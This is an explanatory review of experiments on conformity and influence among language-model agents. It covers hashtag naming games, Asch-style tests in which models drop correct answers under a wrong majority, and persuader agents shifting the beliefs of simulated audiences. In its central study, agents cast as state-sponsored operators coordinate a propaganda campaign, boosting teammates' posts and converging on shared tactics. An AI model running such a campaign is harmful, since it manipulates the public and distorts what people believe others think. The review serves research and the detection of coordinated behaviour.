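H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of responses that use hashtag i. If everyone writes the same hashtag, H is 0. It rises as the group uses more hashtags and uses them more evenly.

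The first event was the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which people had written hashtags for in a previous experiment. Entropy fell steadily in the human groups. It fell more slowly in groups of Gemma and Qwen agents, stayed roughly flat with Llama 3, and rose with DeepSeek-R1. The people also wrote hashtags about causes and effects, such as the earthquake and the displacement of residents, while the agents almost always named the general topic.

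The prompt may explain some of the gap. It told agents they could reuse their previous hashtag but added "don't always do so", which works against convergence. The networks may also differ, since Jha and colleagues illustrate the human game with a fully connected group.

Agreement was weaker on the 2022 Philippine presidential election. In any round, only 10 to 50 percent of agents used the most common hashtag. Entropy over the whole run was around 3, equivalent to about 8 equally common hashtags if the logarithm was base 2, or about 20 if it was natural. Many hashtags named Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr., who came first in the prompt's list of ten candidates. Jha and colleagues suggest randomizing the order.

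DeepSeek agents started with high agreement on a hashtag for the election itself, but lost it through interacting with each other. They hadn't seen each other's hashtags in the first round, so the initial agreement must have come from their shared model and prompt.

Unlike the Fukushima text, the election text offered ten names to choose from and had no single chain of events. Either difference could have made the agents' answers more varied, so the result doesn't show that agents resist agreement on political topics. To find out whether the political topic mattered, researchers would need to compare a political and a neutral story with the same structure.

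### Opinions that agents already lean towards

An agent has no reason to choose "k" over "z", so it loses nothing by following the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that this changes when the options carry even a little meaning. When the options were "yes" and "no", models were so biased toward "yes" that the formula no longer fitted, even though the program kept swapping the two labels to cancel out any bias.

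De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore added a term for the preference:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The model leans towards the first opinion when h is positive and towards the second when h is negative. The study estimated β and h for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social, using almost the same list-of-opinions procedure.

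The outcome depends on whether the majority can outweigh the preference. Suppose that β = 2 and that 95 percent of a group currently holds the second opinion, so m = −0.9. With a mild preference for the first opinion, h = 0.2, an agent chooses it only 6 percent of the time, and support stays near that level. With h = 0.5, an agent chooses it 17 percent of the time, which is enough to start a shift. If every agent updates once per round, average support for the first opinion then rises from 17 percent to 34, 68 and 97 percent over the next three rounds. At β = 2, the preference has to exceed about 0.27 for the group to switch to the first opinion.

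Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to the first. When 90 percent started on the second, nearly all runs ended there. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, however, the groups chose renewable energy from every starting point. The researchers estimate that a majority can keep a group from moving to the side the model prefers on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a Gemini model and about 30 percent for GPT-5 Mini. They call this "collective misalignment", though for many pairs the term only means that the group holds the opinion the model favors less.

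They also added stubborn agents that never change their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the opinion it had leaned against, and the group kept that opinion after they were removed. On energy, even 225 didn't produce a lasting change. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues report that for some pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10 percent of the group are enough.

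The change lasts even though these agents have no memory. When the stubborn agents disappear from the list, the agents they converted are still on it and keep seeing each other. In Liu's experiment, by contrast, the effect of other agents' answers vanished as soon as the program stopped showing them. So a group can stay changed even if none of its members would keep the opinion on its own, and questioning the agents individually afterwards would not detect this.

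The agents in these experiments respond to the number of other agents holding each opinion. They get no reasons for either opinion and have no earlier statements to stay consistent with. This isolates conformity well, but it probably makes them easier to sway than agents with a persona and a history of posts.

### Questions with a right answer

The errors that conformity causes are easier to see when a question has a correct answer. Experiments with such questions follow Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about 32 percent of the time.

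Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested conformity in 12 open-weight models. They kept only the questions that each model answered correctly alone, then asked them again below the same wrong answer from seven invented participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time on average, and 6.7 percent when they had to write out their reasoning first. Each model conformed most on the kinds of task that models found hardest. Some of this may be ordinary instability, since the models gave a different wrong answer from the majority's in 4.4 percent of cases across all conditions.

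One ally who gave the correct answer reduced conformity among Asch's participants to about 5.5 percent. Among the models, an ally made no significant difference on average (14.1 percent). Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, while several smaller ones conformed more. Smaller models generally gave up the wrong answer only when allies approached or formed a majority, which fits the idea that these models respond to how many others give each answer.

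Group labels also affected conformity, even though they contained no information about who was likely to be right. When the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and the wrong majority to "Group Green", conformity fell to 4.2 percent. It rose to 16.4 percent when the wrong majority came from the model's own group.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found much more conformity in four small models. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six invented peers, and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6 percent of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9 percent when all six agreed on a wrong one. Unanimously correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers the models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

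The design exaggerates this asymmetry. In the divided condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer already had the most support. Making the peers unanimously correct added to that support, while making them unanimously wrong shifted it all to a wrong answer. Qu and colleagues add that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

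The procedure matters at least as much as the model. When peers gave wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 percent of its correct answers in Qu and colleagues' study, but no more than 16.9 percent in Soffer and colleagues' study. The studies used different questions. They also differed in how they asked them: Soffer and colleagues asked each question afresh, whereas Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation and asked it to reconsider. Being asked again can itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. Even when all six peers said they were unsure, the four models changed 25.3 percent of their answers.

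Newer and larger models also conform, but selectively. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six such models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to establish which words it preferred. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and again after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

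With ten participants, the share of choices that went to the group's word rose by 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes written that word itself. For words it had never written, the increase was 30 points if they were close in meaning to its favourite, 24 if moderately close, and about zero if distant. Increasing the group from five participants to ten made little difference. The result agrees with Soffer and colleagues' finding about hard tasks, in that models follow a group most readily when their own answer is uncertain, although this isn't strictly a test of true and false answers because a sentence can have several acceptable endings.

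In all these experiments, the agents respond to the majority they see, which may not be the real one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues point out that a minority that posts more, or that a platform promotes, can have as much influence as a larger group. Silence can also mislead agents about what the majority thinks. In the discussions where 80 percent of agents privately opposed a norm and most didn't say so, YS asked the agents afterwards how many others opposed it. Their estimates were 14 to 38 percentage points too low.

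## Simulated campaigns: what changes when agents know their teammates

Agents in a campaign start with a shared goal, whereas those in the laboratory games were given nothing to promote. A campaign's organisers can also tell the agents who their teammates are. To test how much this information matters, Orlando and colleagues ran the ten-and-forty experiment under three conditions.

- **Common goal.** Each campaign agent's prompt names the candidate and the hashtag. It also calls the agent a "state-sponsored operator" in an "orchestrated influence campaign", so the agent can infer that it has teammates, but it doesn't know which accounts they are.
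- **Teammate awareness.** The prompt also lists the other campaign agents by name. It orders the agent to coordinate with them and to keep considering how it can support what they do.
- **Collective decision-making.** The agents get the same list and the same order, and they also hold a private discussion every five rounds. Each agent reads summaries of the group's recent posts and the engagement they received, then makes three recommendations. A separate agent, the "IO Orchestrator", counts how many agents made each recommendation and sends the five most common back to the group.

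Every agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Orlando and colleagues reported three runs per condition in their 2025 preprint and ten in the published paper. The figures below come from the published paper unless otherwise noted.

### Measuring coordination among the ten

Three of the measures describe a network of the campaign agents. A link runs from one agent to another if the first commented on or re-shared the second's posts. With n agents and L links, the usual definitions are:

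- Density = L / [n(n − 1)], the share of possible links that exist. Ten agents have 90 possible links. Density shows how much of the team each agent engages with, but a single re-share counts as much as fifty.
- Clustering = 2e / [k(k − 1)] for an agent with k contacts, where e is the number of pairs among those contacts that have a link between them. The network's score is the average over its agents. It is high when an agent's contacts also engage with one another, and low when everyone engages only with one central account.
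- Reciprocity = (links that the other agent returns) / L. It separates mutual support from a following that goes one way.

These measures overlap. When agents add links at random, more of their contacts become linked to each other and more links get returned, so clustering and reciprocity tend to rise with density.

The other two measures compare what agents post and what they re-share. Both use cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers a and b is

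cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the magnitudes of the lists ensures that only their directions affect the score. For the text of posts, the lists are embeddings. A high score means that two posts are similar in subject and phrasing, though they may take opposite sides.

For co-sharing similarity, which the paper calls "co-retweet", each list records which posts an agent re-shared. Researchers developed this measure to find campaigns on real platforms. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, treat a "surprising lack of independence" between accounts as evidence of coordination. It isn't surprising if two accounts both share a post that everyone is sharing, so the measure gives popular posts less weight. One version of the weight comes from Silva, Pote and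 colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*:

weight of a post = ln(1 + N / m)

where N is the number of accounts and m is the number that shared the post.

Suppose eight of ten agents re-share post P, while posts Q, R and S are each re-shared by two. P has a weight of ln(1 + 10/8) = 0.81, and Q, R and S each have a weight of ln(1 + 10/2) = 1.79. Agent A re-shares P and Q, agent B re-shares P and R, and agent C re-shares Q and S.

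A has one post in common with B and one with C. Without weights, both pairs would score 0.5. With them, the scores are:

cos(A, B) = 0.81² / (0.81² + 1.79²) = 0.17

cos(A, C) = 1.79² / [√(0.81² + 1.79²) × √(1.79² + 1.79²)] = 0.64

A and C score much higher because the post they have in common is one that hardly anyone else shared.

In this experiment, the weighting could make the measure understate coordination when it is most complete. Orlando and colleagues build the network from campaign agents only, so if the weights come from the same ten agents, a post that all ten re-share gets the lowest weight.

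Raw similarity scores can overstate coordination, because active accounts overlap by chance. Silva and colleagues estimated how similar two accounts would be if each drew its items at random in proportion to their popularity. In hashtag data from a Cuban information operation, this chance score was typically about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags and above 0.9 for two that had each used 500. Two real pairs both scored about 0.74, which was suspiciously high for the less active pair but lower than chance would normally produce for the more active one. Orlando and colleagues compare raw scores, so campaign agents would look more coordinated if they simply re-shared more than audience agents.

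### Similar words come with the goal, mutual support with the team

The table compares the campaign agents under the three conditions. The last column gives the range for audience agents.

| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making | Audience agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Clustering | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
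| Similarity of posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Positive tone of comments within the group | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Co-sharing similarity | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Most of the similarity in wording was already there when the agents knew only the goal. Their posts had a similarity score of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the audience in the same condition. Giving the agents their teammates' names and telling them to coordinate added 0.01, and private discussions added another 0.04. In the preprint's three runs, the score rose less, from 0.89 to 0.90 and then 0.91.

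Ten copies of one model with nearly the same prompt would write similar posts anyway. The experiment has no condition in which each copy writes alone, so it doesn't measure how much reading each other's posts added to the similarity. The audience agents are a loose comparison, because they include two opposing political camps and nobody assigned them a message.

They aren't a stand-in for people either. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) simulated Telegram channels modelled on real ones and found the simulated posts about 40 times more homogeneous in meaning than the real posts. A score of 0.63 may therefore be normal for Llama agents with different personas but far too high for a human crowd.

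The agents' treatment of one another changed more. When they were given only the goal, 83 percent of their re-shares went to other campaign agents, although these were 9 of the 49 other accounts. They presumably recognised useful posts by their content, including the hashtag. With the names and the order, this rose to 96 percent. The share of comments that went to teammates rose from 47 to 64 percent, and to 73 percent with discussions.

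Co-sharing also rose, partly because agents chose from a narrower set of sources. If we pick one re-share from each of two campaign agents, the chance that both are of campaign posts is about 69 percent in the common-goal condition (0.83²) and 92 percent with teammate awareness (0.96²). The two agents will therefore re-share the same post more often, even if each chooses at random among the team's posts.

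Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces coordination nearly as strong as holding discussions does, but this depends on the measure. The teammate-awareness condition scored slightly higher than the discussion condition on density and reciprocity, and came close on tone. But it produced only about a fifth of the total rise in the similarity of posts and three eighths of the rise in co-sharing. This makes sense because discussions, unlike a list of names, give agents a way to agree on a message and on which posts to boost.

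The network figures also seem inconsistent. At a density of 0.90, ten agents would have 81 of the 90 possible directed links. With only nine links missing, at most nine could go unreturned, so reciprocity would have to be at least 72/81, or 0.89, but the paper reports 0.70. Perhaps its density counts pairs with a link in either direction, which would remove the conflict. The comparison across conditions still holds as long as all three use the same definition.

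### What the audience did

Orlando and colleagues measure the campaign's impact partly through cascades. A cascade is a campaign post and all the re-shares and comments that descend from it. Its size is the number of posts, its depth is the length of its longest chain, and its breadth is the largest number of posts at any one level.

| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
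|---|---|---|---|
| Audience re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Audience comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Cascade size | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |
| Cascade depth | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Cascade breadth | 2.70 | 3.04 | 3.19 |
| Audience diversity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares with the hashtag | 40% | 44% | 47% |

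Audience agents re-shared campaign posts more often when the campaign was better organised, but they didn't discuss the posts more. The cascades stayed shallow, with an average depth of 0.51. Any post that gets a re-share or comment has a depth of at least 1, so at least about half of the campaign's posts got no response from anyone, including teammates.

Cascade size counts re-shares by teammates as well as by the audience, so it reflects both the campaign's influence on the audience and its support for itself. In the preprint, the average cascade was 0.42 posts larger in the teammate-awareness condition than in the common-goal condition, and audience re-shares were higher by 0.27 per post. Both figures come from the same three runs, so about a third of the growth in cascade size probably came from other sources, such as teammates' responses and replies further down the chain.

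Audience diversity is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. G is 0 if all audience agents interact with campaign agents equally often, and close to 1 if nearly all the interactions come from a single audience agent. Audience diversity barely changed, so the extra re-shares didn't come from a more evenly spread audience.

The hashtag percentages cover all posts on the platform, including those of the ten agents instructed to use the hashtag, so a rise could partly reflect the campaign's own output. In the common-goal condition, the share of original posts with the hashtag also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The published figures for hashtags, audience re-shares, comments and diversity are identical to those in the preprint, so they probably still come from three runs.

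The difference between the political camps is clearer. In every condition, audience agents sympathetic to the campaign took up the hashtag sooner and in greater numbers than opponents did. Orlando and colleagues report in the preprint that over 80 percent of the sympathetic agents who adopted it had done so by the time they had seen it in ten campaign posts. Opponents typically needed many more exposures, and their timing varied widely.

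Sympathetic agents usually adopted the hashtag in the same round as their first interaction with a campaign agent. The definitions partly produce this apparently near-instant influence, because re-sharing a campaign post that contains the hashtag counts as both an interaction and an adoption, with zero delay between them. A few agents had negative delays because they picked up the hashtag from their feed before interacting with any campaign agent.

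Neither the delay nor the number of exposures before adoption differed significantly between conditions. If this holds up, better coordination worked by showing agents the hashtag more often, so that those inclined to use it did, rather than by making each exposure more effective. This would fit Usman and Williamson's result that several sources had no reliable advantage over one at equal exposure.

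The platform may not be a good place to test reach, though. Each agent sees up to 100 posts in its feed, a large part of what 50 accounts write, so the campaign has little room to extend its audience. The paper also describes no ranking by popularity, so teammates can't move each other's posts higher in the feeds of agents outside the team.

Nothing in the experiment measures whether anyone came to prefer the candidate, so it provides evidence of uptake but not of belief change.

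### Why agents said they copied their teammates

Orlando and colleagues also read the explanations that agents gave for their actions. In the teammate-awareness condition, one agent's reason for re-sharing a post was that it had "already gained engagement from several teammates". Another repeated a message much like one that had done well in earlier rounds. A third, described in the preprint, cited solidarity with a teammate whose message it supported.

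The paper calls this a lightweight form of social learning, in which agents see what works for their teammates and imitate it. Such imitation could plausibly lead a group to converge without a planner, and it resembles the copying on the public wiki.

The evidence that agents imitate success is much weaker here than on the wiki, where De Marzo and colleagues could compare agents' choices with what was visible to them. For the campaign agents, the evidence is a handful of their own explanations, with no count of how common such explanations were. The prompt had also told the agents to support their teammates, and an agent that follows this instruction will naturally mention teammates when it explains itself. Hiding the engagement figures from half of the campaign agents would be a better test. If imitation of success drives their choices, the agents who can't see the figures should spread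 their re-shares more evenly over the team's posts.

The strategies from the private discussions have a similar problem, since many of them restate what the agents had just read. Agents repeatedly recommended boosting posts that were doing well, keeping messages consistent, engaging receptive users, promoting one another and using shared phrases. Orlando and colleagues point out that real operations do the same, but the discussion prompt had asked for ideas on "message consistency, audience engagement, and collaborative campaign strategies", and the agents had just seen statistics on which posts were doing well.

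### Did coordination emerge?

In *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, a university news article about the experiment, Ballon (2026) says that a government or political operative first sets the goal and designates the team, yet describes the agents as working "without a single human being in the loop". In the experiment, the researchers set the goal and designated the team. They also ordered the agents to coordinate in two of the three conditions, and in one they scheduled the meetings and supplied the procedure for choosing a strategy. Unlike a scripted botnet, the agents chose their own tactics.

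Calling the coordination "emergent" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the behaviour came from the agents' interactions without anyone specifying it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations with language-model agents, proposes a test for instructions in the prompt. If the simulation would still run without an instruction but the reported behaviour would probably disappear, the instruction may be producing the behaviour. Language models applying this kind of test flagged about half of the audited prompts. In one simulation of fake news, removing a sentence that told agents to show confirmation bias cut the share of believers from 56 to 33 percent.

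The audit covers claims that agents behave like people and exempts studies concerned only with what a group of machines does, so the check applies to the campaign experiment by analogy. The order to coordinate does look like an instruction of this kind. In the common-goal condition, the simulation runs without that order, and the agents support one another less. But that condition also removes the names, so we can't tell which change reduced the support.

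Orlando and colleagues suggest that platform features could trigger organised behaviour merely by revealing who is on the same side. To support this, the experiment would need a condition that gives agents their teammates' names but not the order.

The names alone might well have some effect. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents played games that required consensus, and visible identity labels could split them into factions although the task gave them no reason to form groups. Even neutral shared tags did this. But the labels made it harder for the whole group to agree, and the games had no campaign, so we can't infer from them how strongly a list of names would unite a team.

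Other experiments have separated such factors. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* used a guessing game without direct communication, and gave some agents only a persona and others a persona plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the prompts mentioned no other agent and described a shared store of notes as being for the agent's own convenience. Agents from all four models tested read a partner's intermediate result when they found one there. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano always left such a result themselves, Claude Sonnet 5 did in 9 of 50 trials, and Gemini 3.7 Flash never did in 100. The second study is better evidence of coordination that nobody requested, although it involved a joint task and no audience to influence.

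### How much evidence ten runs provide

The paper's smallest p-values are for post similarity and co-sharing, where every difference from the common-goal condition has p < 0.001. These tests treat each pair of posts or agents as an independent observation. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but each agent belongs to nine of them, so one unusual agent affects nine scores. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) discusses this kind of dependence and the distortion caused by ignoring it. With enough pairs, even the 0.01 increase in post similarity becomes statistically significant, though it is only an eighth of the reported standard deviation.

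Treating each run as one observation, as Usman and Williamson do with their matched sets, would be safer. Orlando and colleagues chose not to test the network measures in this way because ten runs give little statistical power. They may have been too cautious. If the published spreads are standard deviations across runs, as the text suggests, a rough calculation is possible:

standard error of a difference = √[(s₁² + s₂²) / 10]

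For density, the spreads are 0.05 and 0.06, which gives a standard error of about 0.025. The increase of 0.15 with teammate awareness is six times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. For co-sharing, the increase of 0.03 is about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline, while the increase of 0.08 with private discussions is about seven standard errors. By this estimate, the density result, which the paper did not test, is much more secure than the 0.03 increase in co-sharing, which the paper marks as highly significant.

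### The 500-agent version

In the preprint, Orlando and colleagues listed the small scale and the use of only three runs among their main limitations. Ten agents can form only a limited number of links, and once most of these exist, further coordination has little visible effect. The published paper includes the additional runs and a larger simulation of 100 campaign agents and 400 audience agents over 300 rounds. To keep the cost down, each agent had only a 4 percent chance of acting in any round, or about 12 turns in total.

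| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Clustering | 0.064 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| Reciprocity | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Similarity of posts | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.898 |
| Positive tone of comments | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| Co-sharing similarity | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Cascade size | 2.22 | 2.67 | 2.71 |

Density is far lower because an agent with 12 turns can't engage with most of its 99 teammates. That solves the saturation problem, and density still rises by more than half when agents know their teammates. Reciprocity stays at about one and a half times density, so it adds little new information. Clustering rises from 2.3 to about 3 times density, which suggests that the agents formed tighter groups as well as interacting more.

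Orlando and colleagues write that the larger simulation reproduces the same patterns, which is true of the network measures, co-sharing and cascade size. But the effect on tone, which was large among ten agents, almost disappears. The similarity of posts now rises by about 0.05 when the agents get the names and the order, and drops slightly with discussions. The finding that knowing one's teammates barely affects the message may therefore be specific to small teams. The reversal could also be due to chance, because the paper gives no measure of spread for these figures and they seem to come from a single run per condition.

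Orlando and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The platform has no moderators and never suspends an account. Campaign agents make up a fifth of the population, a larger share than in real operations, and they all promote a single hashtag. The researchers therefore present their results as comparisons between conditions, not as estimates of real-world impact. The results also depend on one model. When the researchers tried smaller models, including GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B, the agents often failed to write campaign posts that fitted the conversation around them.

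## Experiments that track belief: persuaders in a network of agents

The hashtag experiment measured uptake but not belief. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* uses a stance probe to measure every audience agent's view of one policy statement, such as "A carbon tax should be imposed on all fossil fuel emissions".

In half of the runs, one campaign agent, or persuader, argues for the statement. In the other half, a second persuader joins the first and argues against it. Each combination of these two settings, five networks, 55 statements and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) is run twice, which gives 4,400 runs of ten rounds each. All the agents in a run use the same model.

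The networks have 18 to 42 accounts and copy the follow links of real Twitter users, without their names or tweets. A single persuader takes the place of the most-followed account. If there is a second persuader, it is placed relatively far from the first in the network. An agent's feed holds up to ten posts with their recent replies. Posts from accounts the agent follows are always eligible for the feed, and any other post has a 30 percent chance of being eligible.

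To set an audience agent's starting opinion, the program measures how close the agent is to each persuader with Personalized PageRank, which estimates how often a random walk that keeps restarting at one account visits another. With one persuader, the closest agent starts at 0.9 on a scale from 0 (against the statement) to 1 (for it), and the most distant at 0.1. With two, the starting score is

b₀ = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

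where s₁ is the agent's closeness to the supporter and s₂ its closeness to the opponent. An agent with s₁ = 0.06 and s₂ = 0.02 starts at 0.75.

### From seven answers to one score

The stance probe offers seven answers, from A ("strongly disagree") through D ("neutral") to G ("strongly agree"), and asks for a single letter. The simulator doesn't just record the letter. It reads the probability that the model gives to each of the seven and averages them:

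b = Σ pₖ (k − 1) / 6

Here pₖ is the probability of the kth answer, so A counts as 0, D as 0.5 and G as 1.

In an invented example, an agent gives C a probability of 0.10, D 0.20, E 0.40, F 0.20 and G 0.10. Its score is (2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.20 + 6 × 0.10) / 6 = 0.67. After the next round, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15, and the score is 0.73. The most likely answer is still E, "lean to agree", so a probe that recorded only the letter would miss the change.

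An average can also hide an agent's uncertainty. An agent that is certain of "neutral" scores 0.5, and so does one that splits its probability evenly between the two extremes. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, therefore report the spread of the probabilities alongside the average. They found that neutral scores from some models, including Llama and Qwen, mostly came from spread-out answers, while other models, including GPT-4o mini, did choose the middle option.

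The probe prompt includes the agent's persona, the posts in its feed and its own recent actions, along with a statement that it can update its beliefs in response to compelling arguments. The score therefore measures the agent's position while it can see the campaign's posts.

### One persuader, two persuaders and the model's own view

With one persuader, scores generally moved toward the persuader's side. Among GPT-4o agents, 53.4 percent had scores that rose by at least 0.10 and ended in favour of the statement. With two persuaders, the share of GPT-4o agents that ended against it grew from 4.5 to 25.5 percent.

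With two persuaders, 57.8 percent of GPT-4o agents started near neutral and then had their beliefs change direction at least twice, about three times the share with one persuader. Part of that increase probably comes from the starting scores, which cluster around the neutral value of 0.5 only when there are two persuaders.

As a baseline, the researchers put the same question to each model with no persona, feed or network. They call the answer the model's prior. Average scores generally moved away from the prior with one persuader, but ended much closer to it with two. The priors differed widely by topic, from roughly "somewhat disagree" for statements about cultural norms, such as the claim that children should always defer to their parents, to roughly "somewhat agree" for social values. For the two GPT models, cultural norms were the only topic on which the average score ended below neutral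 even when nobody argued against the statement.

So when two campaigns roughly cancel out, the model's own leaning may decide the result. Brockers and colleagues separated this leaning from the effect of the other speaker. They gave two agents opinions between −2 and +2 on one of twelve statements, had them argue for five rounds, and measured their opinions after each. Leaving out a factor that makes every term fade over time, the expected shift of an agent with opinion x is, as Brockers and colleagues define it,

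shift = α(x_partner − x) + β_topic(b_topic − x) + β_agree(2 − x) + β_anchor(x_first − x)

The first term is the pull of the partner's opinion, and the second is the pull of the position the model tends toward on that topic. The third is a tendency to agree with any statement. The fourth, which applies only to the agent that speaks second, is the pull of the first speaker's opening position.

Suppose α = 0.2, β_topic = 0.4, b_topic = 1.5 and the other two effects are zero. A doubter at −1 meets a supporter at +1. The doubter moves by 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.4, and the supporter by 0.2 × (−2) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2. Both agents have the same α, and 1.0 of the doubter's 1.4 comes from the pull toward the model's own position, so the doubter's larger movement doesn't mean that the supporter argued better.

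Brockers and colleagues found that the topic term was generally the largest across six models, although the partner's pull tended to exceed it for GPT-4o mini and Grok. Most of the agents' movement came in the first round or two. The researchers also trained Mixtral further on Telegram messages about climate change. When the messages strongly rejected the issue's importance, the position the agents drifted toward became negative, which supports the idea that the topic term reflects what the model learned in training.

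Persuaders may also move toward the views of the agents they are trying to persuade. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 two-agent debates about the cause of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Agents assigned to argue for natural causes moved from 2.59 to 3.89 on a scale where 6 is full support for human causation. Their partners, who had no assigned position, moved less, from 5.33 to 4.81. An extra instruction to manipulate and persuade had no consistent effect. *Belief Cascades* can't detect such a change because it fixes its persuaders' scores at 1 or 0 and never probes them.

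*Belief Cascades* tested the role of content in 32 extra runs that negated the opening post but kept the same network and agents. With two persuaders, negating the post changed GPT-4.1's average change between rounds 1 and 10 from +0.093 to −0.141, and GPT-4o's from +0.043 to −0.085. The paper concludes that the content of the post, rather than the persuader's place in the network, determines the direction of the change.

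With one persuader, GPT-4.1 also reversed, from +0.049 to −0.107, but it isn't clear whether the probe also used the negated statement. If it did, the agents moved away from a persuader who was now arguing against the model's leaning. If it kept the original wording, they moved toward the persuader's new position. Each network in these runs had only four audience agents, and each combination was run only once.

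### Dense and sparse networks

Four of the five networks have between 10 and 26 percent of the possible follow links, and the fifth has 65 percent. The table shows the share of audience agents whose score rose by at least 0.10, both for the dense fifth network and as an average over the four sparser ones.

| Model | One persuader, dense | One persuader, sparser | Two persuaders, dense | Two persuaders, sparser |
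|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 83% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 70% | 49% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 69% | 68% | 55% |

With all four models, the dense network had fewer rising agents when there was one persuader and more when there were two. The researchers suggest that in a dense network, the other agents' messages drown out a lone persuader, but when there are two persuaders, the many links reinforce whichever side gets ahead.

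The starting scores offer a simpler explanation for the result with one persuader. In a dense network almost every agent is close to the most-followed account, so nearly all the agents started out agreeing somewhat or strongly and had less room to rise by 0.10. This doesn't explain the result with two persuaders, where starting scores are symmetric around 0.5. But there is only one dense network, with 30 accounts, and anything else unusual about it could be responsible. Running the dense network again with randomly assigned starting scores would test the first explanation, and testing the second would require several dense networks.

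### Direct and relayed exposure

An audience agent can see a persuader's message directly or through another audience agent's repost, quote or comment. The study counts the second kind as relayed exposure if the agent passing the message on is currently on that persuader's side.

The researchers then estimated how the change in an agent's score in a round depends on what it saw:

Δb = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

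Each x is the number of exposures of one kind, such as direct exposures to the supporter, and its β is the change in score associated with one more exposure of that kind if the others stay the same. The constant α is the average change for an agent with no exposures, and ε is whatever remains unexplained.

| Exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One persuader, direct | 0.0000 | +0.0007 | −0.0002 | −0.0007 |
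| One persuader, relayed | −0.0005 | +0.0001 | −0.0004 | −0.0002 |
| Supporter of two, direct | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Opponent of two, direct | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
| Supporter of two, relayed | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Opponent of two, relayed | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

With two persuaders, a supporter and an opponent, direct exposure to either one was associated with movement toward that persuader. A single exposure made little difference, but agents had about 50 exposures to each side over ten rounds. Together, these add up to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 toward the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 toward the opponent, depending on the model.

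The opponent's advantage might reflect a general tendency to give more weight to negative messages. It might also come from the wording of the negated statements or from the opponent's choice of rhetoric, and the design can't separate these explanations.

Relayed messages from the opponent added up to only 0.015 to 0.053. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception in that each relayed message from the opponent counted as much as a direct one. The total was still small, so agents must have received far fewer relayed messages. Audience agents who amplified a persuader's position had typically already moved considerably toward it. So there is some evidence of a two-step flow, but most of the measured association is with the persuaders' own posts.

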